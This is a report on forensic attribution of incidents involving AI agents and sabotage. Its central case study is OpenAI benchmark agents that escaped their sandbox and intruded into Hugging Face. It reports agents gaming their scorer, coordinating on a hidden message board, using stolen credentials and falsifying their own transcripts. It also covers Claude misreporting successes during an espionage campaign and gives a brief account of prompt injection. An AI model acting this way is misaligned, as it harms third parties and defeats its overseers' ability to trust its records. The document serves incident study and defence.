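To classify an action, an investigator starts from the tool call that carried it out and works backwards through the transcript to find what prompted it, which could be a user's message, an entry in the agent's memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. OpenClaw keeps records of each. Messages that arrive through Telegram carry the sender's name, handle and account number. One file defines the scheduled jobs, and another logs each run. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, the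 main agent's transcript records the task.

Agents can also follow instructions planted by an outsider, as in the EchoLeak case, a technique called prompt injection. Gruber and Hilgert's scale has no category for this, and in a transcript it can look as though the agent acted on its own. It needs its own row:

| What happened | Records that support it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user instructed the action | A message from an identified sender asks for it, and the tool call follows | Somebody else may have been using the sender's chat account |
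| The agent inferred it from an unclear instruction | A message sets a goal, and the agent's reasoning connects the goal to the action | The reasoning may be an incomplete summary |
| The agent started it | No message or standing instruction leads to it, and the agent created the job or subagent itself | A person may have set up the job weeks earlier, in a transcript the investigator lacks |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Something the agent read just beforehand contains the instruction, and no user message does | The operator may have planted the text in order to blame an outsider |
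| Indeterminate | The records conflict or are missing | Missing records may be an accident or a cover-up |

The session that a canary search finds contains the text the operator's software sent to the model, which normally includes the user's messages and the pages the agent read. If the operator blames a planted instruction, that instruction should appear in the provider's copy of the input at the right time.

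Investigators should also ask what the operator could see. For some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the agent's final answer, although the transcript on disk also contains its reasoning and tool use. An operator who claims not to have known what the agent was doing may therefore be telling the truth, even though the evidence was on their own computer.

Some of the context can't be recovered because OpenClaw doesn't save the exact text it assembled for each model call. An investigator can partly rebuild an old memory file from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't record changes that the operator made directly in a text editor. The line between an instruction and an inference also depends on how literally the investigator reads the instruction. Gruber and Hilgert offer the scale as a way to organise evidence, and they did not test whether two investigators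 would put the same action in the same category.

Without the operator's messages to the agent, the post attacking Scott Shambaugh would count as indeterminate. The scale doesn't cover whether an operator is legally responsible for something nobody ordered.

When an outsider hijacks an agent, a canary trace leads to the wrong person. Chocron and colleagues point out that the session still belongs to the operator's account, although the attacker is the immediate cause. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its access keys for several model providers. The attacker used the keys against the company and others, and a later campaign against about thirty AI companies came from the same infrastructure. A trace of the testing system's calls would have led to the company whose keys were stolen. To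 identify the attacker, investigators have to find out who wrote the planted text and who received the stolen data.

### Which model acted

An investigator with access to the operator's machine can often easily find out which model an agent used. OpenClaw's configuration file names the default model, its session index can record the model for each session, and the transcript records any change of model during a session. An investigator who reads only the configuration file could name the wrong model.

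These records show which model the operator's software requested, but some services answer with a different one. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude over one ten-day period and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. A criminal group did the reverse, selling cheap "Claude" access and passing the requests to a different model. If an operator ran an agent on what it believed was Kimi, the transcript would list Kimi, but a canary search might find a match at Anthropic, under one of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Moonshot used. An authority should therefore send its request to every participating provider, not just the one in the agent's settings.

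Investigators can also try to identify a model from its output. Some developers watermark that output with statistical patterns in word choice, and researchers have fingerprinted models by their answers to chosen questions. Chocron and colleagues argue that neither method can replace canaries, because neither identifies the customer who made a call. They add that paraphrasing easily destroys watermarks based on word choice. Still, a fingerprint could help an authority decide which provider to ask first.

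### Giving agents an identity in advance

A canary search would be unnecessary if agents carried proof of who was responsible for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this among its principles as "traceable identity". Each agent would have a unique identifier that others can verify, along with temporary credentials that state what it may do and that it cannot pass on. Model developers would vouch for the underlying model and signal changes to it, agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and cloud platforms would tie each credential to the environment it was issued for, so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere.

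Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a system. In *AgentDID* (2026), whoever controls an agent registers an identifier for it, and the agent then collects signed credentials from issuers that other parties trust. Before signing, an issuer checks which language model the agent runs and whether it has the tools it claims. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent by its algorithm, its behaviour, a cryptographic proof of identity and a record of ownership and delegation, which ties the agent to a human who already has a verified identity. The scheme puts humans and AI systems in separate categories, so an agent cannot pass as the person responsible for it.

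Official standards for agent identity were at an early stage in 2026. On 5 February NIST published a concept paper proposing a demonstration of identity and authorisation for agents, and asked for comments on what the project should cover. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the project is meant to produce a practical guide for businesses using commercially available technology. Later that month NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, which also deals with identity, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

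These schemes would help most with careless operators, who have no reason to hide. A criminal won't register an agent honestly, and a registered agent can still do harm that its owner never ordered. The schemes could still help against criminals if enough websites and services refused agents without credentials, since an attacker would then have to steal or forge them. Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol to work without any registration, so it could cover unregistered agents.

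### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Unlike the cases so far, which began with a victim noticing harm, an investigation can also begin with the account. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious accounts and had to work out whom they had been used to target. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying targets and authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies.

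The report has a good deal of evidence that people ordered the attacks. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at the peak came several times a second, too fast for a person typing. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, people instructed the campaign, and Claude inferred most of the individual steps from broad instructions.

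Claude also reported successes to its operators that had not happened, such as obtaining passwords that did not work. A provider that relied on the model's reports would therefore overcount the break-ins. Anthropic says it confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The report gives no evidence for the link to China, though The Stack quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in it. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

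Working hours are weak evidence, even when genuine, because many people in China with no ties to the government keep the same hours and holidays. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, especially if the group had used the same servers before, but its strength depends on which servers they were and who else could use them. Anthropic did not publish those details.

Security researchers complained about this gap, and Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, noted that the report contained no indicators. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that other organisations can use indicators to search their own systems for the same tools and addresses, and so learn whether the same group attacked them. Indicators would also have let other security firms compare the campaign with Chinese operations they had tracked themselves.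 Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners defend themselves, but everyone else has to take the attribution on trust. Because the group relied mostly on freely available tools, its code would have done little to identify it, and its addresses and accounts would have been more useful.

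Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that a Chinese state group seeking secrecy would choose an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, over one it could run privately. Saade thought the group wanted to be seen. The choice of model could also be a reason to doubt the attribution. Anthropic's 2026 report later weakened both interpretations by describing several more Chinese operations that used Claude, including one by an espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Apparently many Chinese users accept the risk of detection in return for a capable model.

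That 2026 report also publishes indicators for a number of its cases, including internet addresses and domain names. It gives more detail about who was responsible, placing the espionage group's operators in Changsha and identifying two of them as university students. For a Russian espionage group, Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the same actor to Midnight Blizzard, an established hacking group, so other firms can compare findings. The report also warns that skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an attack, because AI now lets lone criminals run operations that used to need a well-funded team. Outsiders still can't see the account logs, so they can check where an attack came from more easily than who was giving Claude its instructions.

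## Worked case: how the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 began with its own customer accounts. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face had a log of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but at first neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### What Hugging Face had by 16 July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its security team cut the attacker's access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 attacker actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters. The team recovered them from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, a rented computer for running programs in isolation.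 The count starts while the agents were still confined to a third party's sandbox, before they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said the agents seemed to run on a framework meant for security research. It had not identified the model, but said the model could be either a jailbroken hosted one, meaning someone had used prompts to get past its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run privately. The company had also reported the incident to law enforcement.

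OpenAI was running the agents itself as part of a test, and most of them used a research model that it had never released, so neither possibility was right. Given what it knew, Hugging Face had reasonably assumed that an outside attacker was using somebody else's model. An investigator who ruled out one of the two possibilities would have become more confident in the other and still been wrong.

### What OpenAI had by 16 July

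The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company's first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also saw agents leaving each other messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

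Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. The alert that followed on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. On 8 July, agents in the new runs set up another message board and reached the internet.

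After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then the transcripts of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face were at least four days old.

A third alert, on 19 July, started the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI. A monitoring tool had picked up unusual activity involving the Artifactory server's identities, and responders again traced it to ExploitGym. At first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI says this activity, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The discovery therefore depended on the agents setting off an alert with a separate attack.

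### The link on 20 July

While following up the alert, OpenAI's security team found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its investigation.

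Whoever filled the storage account had the same credentials as the Hugging Face attacker, but this does not show that they were the same party. Some Hugging Face credentials were public: on 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 in a public dataset, where a stranger could also have found them. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much better evidence, because only an intruder should have had it. OpenAI does not specify which kind the two matching credentials were. Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replacement does not prove theft, but OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had detected the theft of these two.

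The server name points to OpenAI, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers might appear in Hugging Face's records for innocent reasons. An attacker could also have planted the name to implicate OpenAI, but few outsiders would have known what OpenAI called a server on its internal network.

Relying on the storage account alone would have been misleading, because it belonged to a user of the service whose login had been exposed online. Anyone who found the login could have used the account.

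The three matches are much stronger together. If they were a coincidence, a second attacker must have used the same storage account in the same few days, held the same credentials and left OpenAI's server name behind. The matches aren't fully independent, because the agents kept the credentials in the account. A stranger with the login could have found them there, which would explain two of the matches but not the server name. OpenAI says its confidence grew similarly. The credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident, the other matches supported this, and OpenAI concluded that day that its agents' activity was "likely" related. It told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it publicly announced its responsibility.

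The transcripts later removed any serious doubt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research sent three researchers to read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail how the agents planned and carried out the attack. The researchers also found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut the attacker off.

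### Why Hugging Face could not have found out alone

Most of the indicators available to Hugging Face led to other victims, because the agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts, a hijacked sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and the borrowed storage account. Hugging Face could not recognise the main model from its behaviour either, because nobody outside OpenAI had used it. Even if Hugging Face had identified OpenAI from the server name, it would have needed OpenAI's records to rule out an innocent explanation or a false flag.

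A canary search would probably have failed too, because the agents had already stopped and their calls came from an internal test rather than a customer's account.

OpenAI, by contrast, could have identified the source of the intrusion without Hugging Face's private evidence. It had the transcripts, but no reason to check them. From 16 July it also had a public description of an intrusion by agents that seemed to be built for security research, which closely resembled its own test. When a victim reports an attack by agents of unknown origin, other AI companies that run hacking tests should search their own test records as well as their customers' logs.

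### Which agents, and on whose orders

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

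OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack a particular target program using only a particular flaw, not to break into Hugging Face. Many of the orders for the intrusion came from other agents. One agent, which had named itself PHASEONE followed by a number, issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it picked often passed work on to others. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the attack as a whole counts as started by the agents, but many individual agents were following instructions from their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, which may explain why they complied, but Wijk and colleagues did not have permission to investigate that.

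The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents cared more about learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's own figures fit that explanation fairly well. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If those tasks had no solution, searching for one would have been of little use. Under either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might improve their test scores.

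### The activity in May

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts before the July intrusion. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a missing protein database file and guessed that Hugging Face had it. It searched the site with a user's access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository and a small web application on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May episode is connected with the July intrusion.

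In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that the May activity went further. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Claims Journal, reports his claim that agents took over two user accounts and, as early as 13 May, used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had disclosed the 13 May event in its report and had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found.

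Both statements can be true. OpenAI's report does mention 13 May, but only to say that one agent had used one token to look for a file. The researchers' complaint is about what was missing, and they seem to be right about that. It is less clear whether OpenAI left the rest out or had not found it. Two people familiar with a separate incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

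The evidence for who was behind the May probing is weaker than for July. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the probing matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective agreed with the attribution, but others could have imitated that behaviour. The attribution is more credible because the date matches the one in OpenAI's report and because OpenAI, in its reported reply, did not dispute that its agents were responsible.

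Wiedermann-Moeller also argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but OpenAI caught its agents misbehaving on 27 June and again on 5 July, and resumed the tests within days.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

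The agreement covered seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, including which models took part, what they had been told to do, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the May activity, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, any attacks on other targets, the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. The three researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not asked to check it. The public account of how OpenAI made the link on 20 July therefore comes from the company alone, without independent review.

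OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, other than the scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

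They had better access to the raw evidence than to the company's decisions. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for traces of the intrusion. An investigator should be wary of a sample chosen by the party under investigation, even in good faith. The three said in their draft that the data were incomplete. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had touched the main message board. They already had some of these, so the total was about 1,300.

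They then tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so together they captured a little over 90% of that activity. This check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, but it can't reveal messages that agents had deleted from the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board but could not rule that out.

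The inquiry is good evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and of how they organised the attack. OpenAI has little reason to invent transcripts that incriminate it, and the transcripts agree with what Hugging Face saw. We can learn almost nothing from the inquiry about what OpenAI's staff should have noticed, or whether there were other victims. The lack of an admission on these points is weaker evidence than an admission would be, and OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered.

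### False entries in the transcripts

The agents had an incentive to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read them to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and shared the method on the board.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such false tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests like this one. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

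Investigators who use transcripts to attribute an incident have to consider whether the agents also hid something larger. Wijk and colleagues doubt it. They argue that a deception that leaves no trace is far more sophisticated than a crude test, so if agents had managed one, some attempts of intermediate quality should have turned up. An agent also had to prepare the deception in steps that its transcript recorded, so an investigator can often see the point after which the record is unreliable. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on having seen most of the attempts. Agents also tried to erase entries from their transcripts afterwards. The researchers found no case where this worked, but they did not examine the period after 13 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

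OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts it gave the researchers. OpenAI's systems may have correctly recorded false outputs from the tools. If so, the logs were not altered but are still wrong about what the agent did.

Investigators could check the transcripts against Hugging Face's log. However, the log came partly from the agents' own files, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in it.

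### AI models as forensic analysts

Both teams relied on AI because there was too much material for people to read in full. Most of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and Hugging Face had thousands of actions to sort.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for its analysis, but the providers' safety systems blocked its requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands, and the systems could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It does not conclude that providers should drop their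 safeguards.

The METR and Redwood team hit the same kind of block when using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI lifted it. A victim without an arrangement with a provider cannot count on the block being lifted, and may need the analysis more urgently.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, also did most of the team's analysis. It produced more than a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues could check only part of them. It made mistakes that took a while to catch, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

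The researchers also found that the AI analyst tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

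They saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed. Their method would not have been reliable if the model had been deceiving them. Their figures for the number of agents, messages and false outputs all depend to some degree on the model's work. The basic attribution depends on it much less, because the credentials, the server name and the storage account came from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own inquiries.

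They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have covered this much material in six days without AI. An easier improvement would be to have an unrelated model repeat the main counts. OpenAI could run an open-weight model on its own premises, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, to avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor. The investigators could then read the transcripts on which the two models disagreed.

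## Telling sabotage from failure, and finding the saboteur

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked because it had a log of the attacker's commands. When a training run stalls or an AI service goes down, investigators often have no such log and must first find out whether there was an attack at all. Usually there wasn't, because large AI systems break often.

### How often things break anyway

Companies train large models on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. The GPUs work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model is the usual baseline for failure rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78% of the stops.

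Meta has since published figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers and sorts 678 interruptions by cause. Faulty GPU memory accounted for 23% and software bugs for 7%, and only seven interruptions remained unexplained. However, some of the labels, such as "system reboot", describe a symptom, and a deliberate stop could receive the same label.

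Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes. Meta took about ten minutes to recover at that size with conventional methods, which would leave 44% of the time for training if failures came every 18 minutes. Meta has since redesigned its training method to raise that to 80%.

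Services that answer customers' requests also fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's finding that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5% a month. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a five-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service in 2021, which began when network devices failed and cost the company $34 million. A rush of customers can also overload a service much as a denial-of-service attack does, in which someone floods it with traffic. Investigators can often tell the two apart by checking who sent the requests, since real customers mostly have established accounts and want the answers to their requests.

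With failure rates this high, counting failures reveals only crude sabotage. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, Meta's 32,000-GPU job would stop about 64 times a week. If the stops were independent, the weekly count would typically vary by about eight in either direction, because the standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root. A saboteur who caused one extra stop a day would raise the average to about 71, which is within normal variation. Real counts vary even more, because one bad machine can cause many stops.

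The lack of a broken part isn't suspicious. *Leto* (2026) reports that in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%.

### Faults that do not stop the run

A saboteur who wanted to harm a model unnoticed would probably let the training run continue but make the result worse. Some strategists expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists the difficulty of attribution among the reasons to doubt this.

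Ordinary faults can also degrade a run quietly. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54 days of Llama 3 training to this, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports that ByteDance monitored 9,600 GPUs for three months and found 5,948 failures that gave no explicit error, about one in seven of the total. Network congestion can slow a run without stopping it, and *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that such slowdowns last 72 minutes on average.

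An investigator can learn a lot from whether the problem follows the machine or the software. Meta traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, though each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta also built a test that repeats the same calculation on many servers and compares the saved results. A server whose result differs from the rest is probably faulty, although someone could have tampered with it.

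If every server produces the same wrong result, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the code or the data. It could still be a bug rather than sabotage, so the investigator needs the record of changes to see who made the relevant change, whether they had a reason to make it, and whether anyone reviewed it.

A problem that affects only a company's most valuable run deserves more suspicion, since a saboteur would choose that run. But *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training loads can bring out defects that factory tests missed, so the most valuable run may also be the most likely to expose bad chips.

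Signs of concealment are much harder to explain as accidents. A worn-out chip doesn't delete the record of a code change, and a bug rarely activates only on one particular company's equipment. A sensor can get stuck on a normal reading by accident, but many sensors are unlikely to do so just as the equipment starts to fail.

### Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges

The best-known example of sabotage that looked like wear is Stuxnet, malicious software that security firms identified in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that often broke even without interference.

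*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the attackers behind Stuxnet could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten the machines' lives instead, because sudden mass destruction would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly easily. During attacks by the earlier version of Stuxnet, the control room displayed recorded readings from normal operation. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

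In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) had to work out whether machines were failing more than usual, as someone investigating a training run would. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. For the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak, that is up to about 870 failures a year, or a little over 200 in three months. Iran replaced about 1,000 within a few months in late 2009 and early 2010.

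That was far above the normal rate, but it did not prove sabotage. IAEA inspectors who examined the broken machines could not tell why they had failed, according to CBS News, and Iranian officials said they were refurbishing machines that had been idle. Iran might also have installed a batch with bad parts. Albright and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because bad parts did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during those months, which helped hide the problem.

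The code provided better evidence, because bad parts could not explain the motor frequencies written into it. One attack routine returned the motors to 1,064 Hz, which a government official had told Albright's institute in 2008 was the normal frequency of Iran's centrifuges. Another raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz, roughly the speed at which the rotors would break apart.

The published evidence shows what Stuxnet's attackers were aiming at, but not how much damage they did. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the centrifuge losses at Natanz, but said that questions remained, including whether the plant used the equipment the code was looking for. By October 2011 their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), was stating as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner still allowed in 2013 that the problems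 at Natanz could in theory have had a completely different cause. The evidence supports the more cautious accounts better than the Institute's later claim.

Sabotage of a calculation is a closer parallel to sabotage of a training run. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malicious software from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into engineering and physics simulations. SentinelLABS points out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed it. The software could also spread to other computers on the same network, so a check on a neighbouring machine might have given the same wrong answer. A company that doubts its training results should therefore repeat the calculation on separately built machines, using a trusted copy of the code.

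If investigators search for malicious code and find none, a fault becomes more likely, but a quick search doesn't rule out sabotage. Fast16 and the first version of Stuxnet were both in a public collection of suspicious files for years before anyone understood them.

### What links an intrusion to an intruder

Once investigators have established that there was an intruder, they can use several kinds of evidence to identify the attacker, some of which are much easier to fake than others.

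| Evidence | What it can show | How cheaply an attacker can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Network infrastructure | Which servers and accounts the attacker used, when they paid for them, and links to earlier attacks | Cheaply, by renting a server abroad under a false name. Using a server that another group really controls is much harder |
| Tools and code | Who wrote the program, or whose work they copied | Cheaply if the code is public. Making every trace in a file agree takes much more work |
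| Working hours | The attacker's time zone, weekends and holidays | Almost free, but the attacker has to keep to the false schedule throughout |
| Choice of target | Who stood to gain, and what the attacker already knew | Expensively, since it means spending effort on targets of no use to the attacker |
| Insider access | Whose account made the change, and who had the knowledge to make it | A stolen password is cheap, but detailed inside knowledge is not |

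Insider cases look the simplest, because the company has its own records of who did what. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). Reuters reported that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) over code manipulation and unauthorised changes (Mo and Goh, 2024). ByteDance called rumours that the case involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". The public account comes mostly from ByteDance, which had an interest in both the accusation and the size of the loss. An outside investigator would want to see the change records and check whether anyone else could have used the intern's account.

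An insider may also help without knowing it. Langner thinks Stuxnet reached Natanz on the laptops and memory sticks of contractors, so tracing the software would lead an investigator to a contractor who had done nothing wrong. The knowledge an attack required is a better clue, because attackers can't fake knowledge they don't have. Langner found that the attackers knew the plant's valves and pressure sensors in detail, and Albright and colleagues noted that if Natanz was the target, the attackers must have had information that even the IAEA lacked. Few organisations could have obtained it.

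### Olympic Destroyer, a false flag

On 9 February 2018, around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down the Games' Wi-Fi, display screens and website. The malware, which security firms named Olympic Destroyer, also disabled the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort.

Investigators traced the attackers' infrastructure through five countries without learning where the attackers were. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, reports that an infected hotel computer had contacted a server in Argentina. A Bulgarian company had sold access to the server to a customer whose address was in Norway, but the address belonged to a service that hides its users' locations. Another lead, a suspicious web domain, had a Swedish contact address and an email account that also appeared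 in the records of a small network in Kazakhstan. The attackers had bought the server on 10 October 2017, so they had been preparing for about four months.

The attackers worked mostly outside Korean office hours, perhaps because of their own time zone or to avoid being noticed.

Within days, security companies had reported that the code resembled NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017, as well as the work of Chinese hacking groups and of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Microsoft said it had found a particular hacking tool in the software, then withdrew the claim. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, did not attribute it to anyone and suggested that so many unrelated similarities might be a false flag.

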